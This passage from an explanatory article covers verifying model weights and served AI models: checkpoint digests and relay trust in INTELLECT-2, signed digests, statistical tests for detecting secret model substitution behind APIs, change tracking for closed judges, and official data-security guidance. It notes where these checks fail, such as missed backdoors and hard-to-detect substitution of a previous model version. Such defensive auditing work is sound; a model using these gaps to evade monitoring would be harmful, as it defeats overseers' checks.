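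After each update, the training machines split the checkpoint into shards and sent them to a network of relay servers. Each worker downloaded the shards, joined them and computed the SHA-256 digest of the result. The worker then compared its digest with a reference digest that the training machines had computed and sent to all the relays with the checkpoint's other metadata.

If the digests differed, the worker discarded the checkpoint and tried the next available one. It didn't download the same checkpoint again, because a newer one would probably have replaced it by the time the download finished. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 64 gigabytes, so hashing it at 2 gigabytes per second takes 32 seconds. The check covered only the assembled file, so the worker had to discard the whole download if one shard was damaged.

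Digests for each shard would have avoided this, and would also have let workers pass weights directly to each other without trusting each other. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this peer-to-peer design because it was more complex and would have revealed workers' IP addresses to their peers, some of which might attack them or flood them with traffic. Relays hide workers' addresses from each other, and each relay's firewall accepts connections only from active workers.

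Workers have to trust the relays, however. The reference digest travels through the same servers as the weights, and Jaghouar and colleagues don't mention a signature on it in their account of the check. Like a mirror that supplies its own digests, a relay could therefore get an altered checkpoint accepted, unless the worker took the digest from an honest relay.

INTELLECT-2 also checks workers' answers with a method called TOPLOC. With every answer, the worker submits a compact record of the model's internal values, which slows the worker by about 1%. A trusted validator recomputes the values and compares them, which takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answer. If a relay gave a worker altered weights, the validator should reject the worker's answers, provided it got its own weights from another source, but the worker might be penalized despite being honest.

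The company in Shanghai doesn't need to trust its relays if it signs each checkpoint's digest together with the name of the training run and the round number. Its 200 machines need only the public key, installed in advance. A relay could then delay or block a checkpoint, but couldn't alter it or pass off round 40 as round 41. The signature protects the weights however they travel, including peer to peer, though peer-to-peer delivery would still expose each machine's address to the others.

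### Models reached only through an interface

These checks don't work for a reward model or AI judge that runs on somebody else's servers. The company sends text and receives a score or an answer, so it has no file to hash. If the provider replaces the judge halfway through labelling 60,000 pairs, the last 30,000 labels will come from a different model.

Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a model's answers with those of the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted copy. They count how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers. If *S* is the average number of matches, the test computes

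$$S(\text{trusted},\text{trusted}) + S(\text{served},\text{served}) - 2\,S(\text{trusted},\text{served})$$

If the trusted and served answers come from the same model, the result is close to zero. Suppose trusted answers match each other in 30 positions on average, served answers match each other in 28, and a trusted answer matches a served one in only 20. The result is then 30 + 28 − 2 × 20 = 18, which suggests that the models differ.

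At a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test detected changes such as lower precision or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whereas chance alone would explain about 1.6.

Honest providers also use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a newer test that allows for this and looks for providers who send only some requests to a cheaper model. For each answer, it computes

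$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s_t* is the surprisal of token *t*, a measure of how unlikely the token is under the claimed model, and *H_t* and *σ_t²* are the mean and variance of *s_t* under that model. If an answer has a total surprisal of 34, and the expected total is 20 with a standard deviation of 4, its score is (34 − 20)/4 = 3.5.

The test first finds the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of settings an honest provider might use. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from one Qwen model, it raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 do. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The next table shows how often the test detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with another model instead of Qwen3.8-27B.

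| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous version of a model is one of the likelier substitutes and the hardest to detect. In the last row, the detection rate for longer answers was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the 2024 test and another older one to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions tested on short answers. The 77.4% figure therefore applies only when the trusted copy uses the same settings as the service.

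An audit with the newer test costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU, but it requires the claimed model's weights. It can't test a closed judge or a reward model that returns only a score. A judge's single-letter reply also provides much less evidence than the answers in these experiments, which were up to 30 or 400 tokens long.

For a closed judge, the company can at least test whether the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request one token and record the probabilities the service reports for it. They could detect a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many services return only text, without these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a method for them that also uses only the first token of each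 answer. Neither method helps if the provider was already serving the wrong model when the company took its first measurements.

A reward model that returns the same score for the same input is easier to monitor. The company can save its scores for 500 fixed pairs and request them again before each labelling session. If an update changes the scores of 1% of all pairs, the chance that none of the 500 changes is

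$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

This calculation treats the 500 pairs as a random sample, and the test would probably miss a backdoor.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests would raise two or three false alarms a year, so the company should repeat a failed test before acting on it. If the repeat also fails, the company should pause labelling and review every label made since the last successful test, which requires saving the date of each label. A passed test is weaker evidence, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the 2024 test on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service. If the judge's identity matters, running an open model in-house is safer because the company can hash it.

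### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official guidance for preference data is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which explicitly covers data for alignment and RLHF. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Europe's main document on the subject is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI based it partly on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and the provisions summarised here are nearly identical in both.

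| Subject | NSA and partners | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | Hash data in storage and transit; check web-hosted data on download and discard anything that fails | Developers "shall" release hashes for model components they make available to others |
| Signatures | Sign original datasets and every revision, using methods that resist quantum computers | No specific requirement |
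| Provenance | Keep a signed, append-only record of changes to data | Developers "shall" document where public training data came from and how they used it |

The NSA guidance also supports checking at load, since it recommends verifying a training database's certificate whenever a training run uses the database. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the database. The advice on quantum-resistant signatures is harder to follow with existing tools. ECDSA, the signature method in Gan and Ghodsi's system, would not meet it.

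The European documents require hashes only for model components, so a group that publishes only a preference dataset could comply without releasing any. They describe the hashes as a way to verify authenticity, but a hash alone doesn't identify the publisher. Both documents also require teams to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, which may reveal faults that a matching hash can't.

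Both recommend that developers record the address from which they obtained public training data, and the time, so that they can later find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected it. The company in Shanghai should therefore record the mirror's address as well as the dataset's name on the hub.

None of the three documents is legally binding by itself. The UK code defines "shall" as a requirement of a voluntary code. In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim conformance, and a customer could require conformance in a contract. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. Companies may have separate duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

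National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. In January 2026, a notice on Wired-Gov, a UK public-sector news site, said the British government would soon update its code to match. The code's official page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no update in May.

The UK code may not cover mirrors, since it describes organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them as unlikely to be in scope. It also isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research and don't intend to deploy them. The company in Shanghai therefore can't assume that either the mirror or the university group follows the code.
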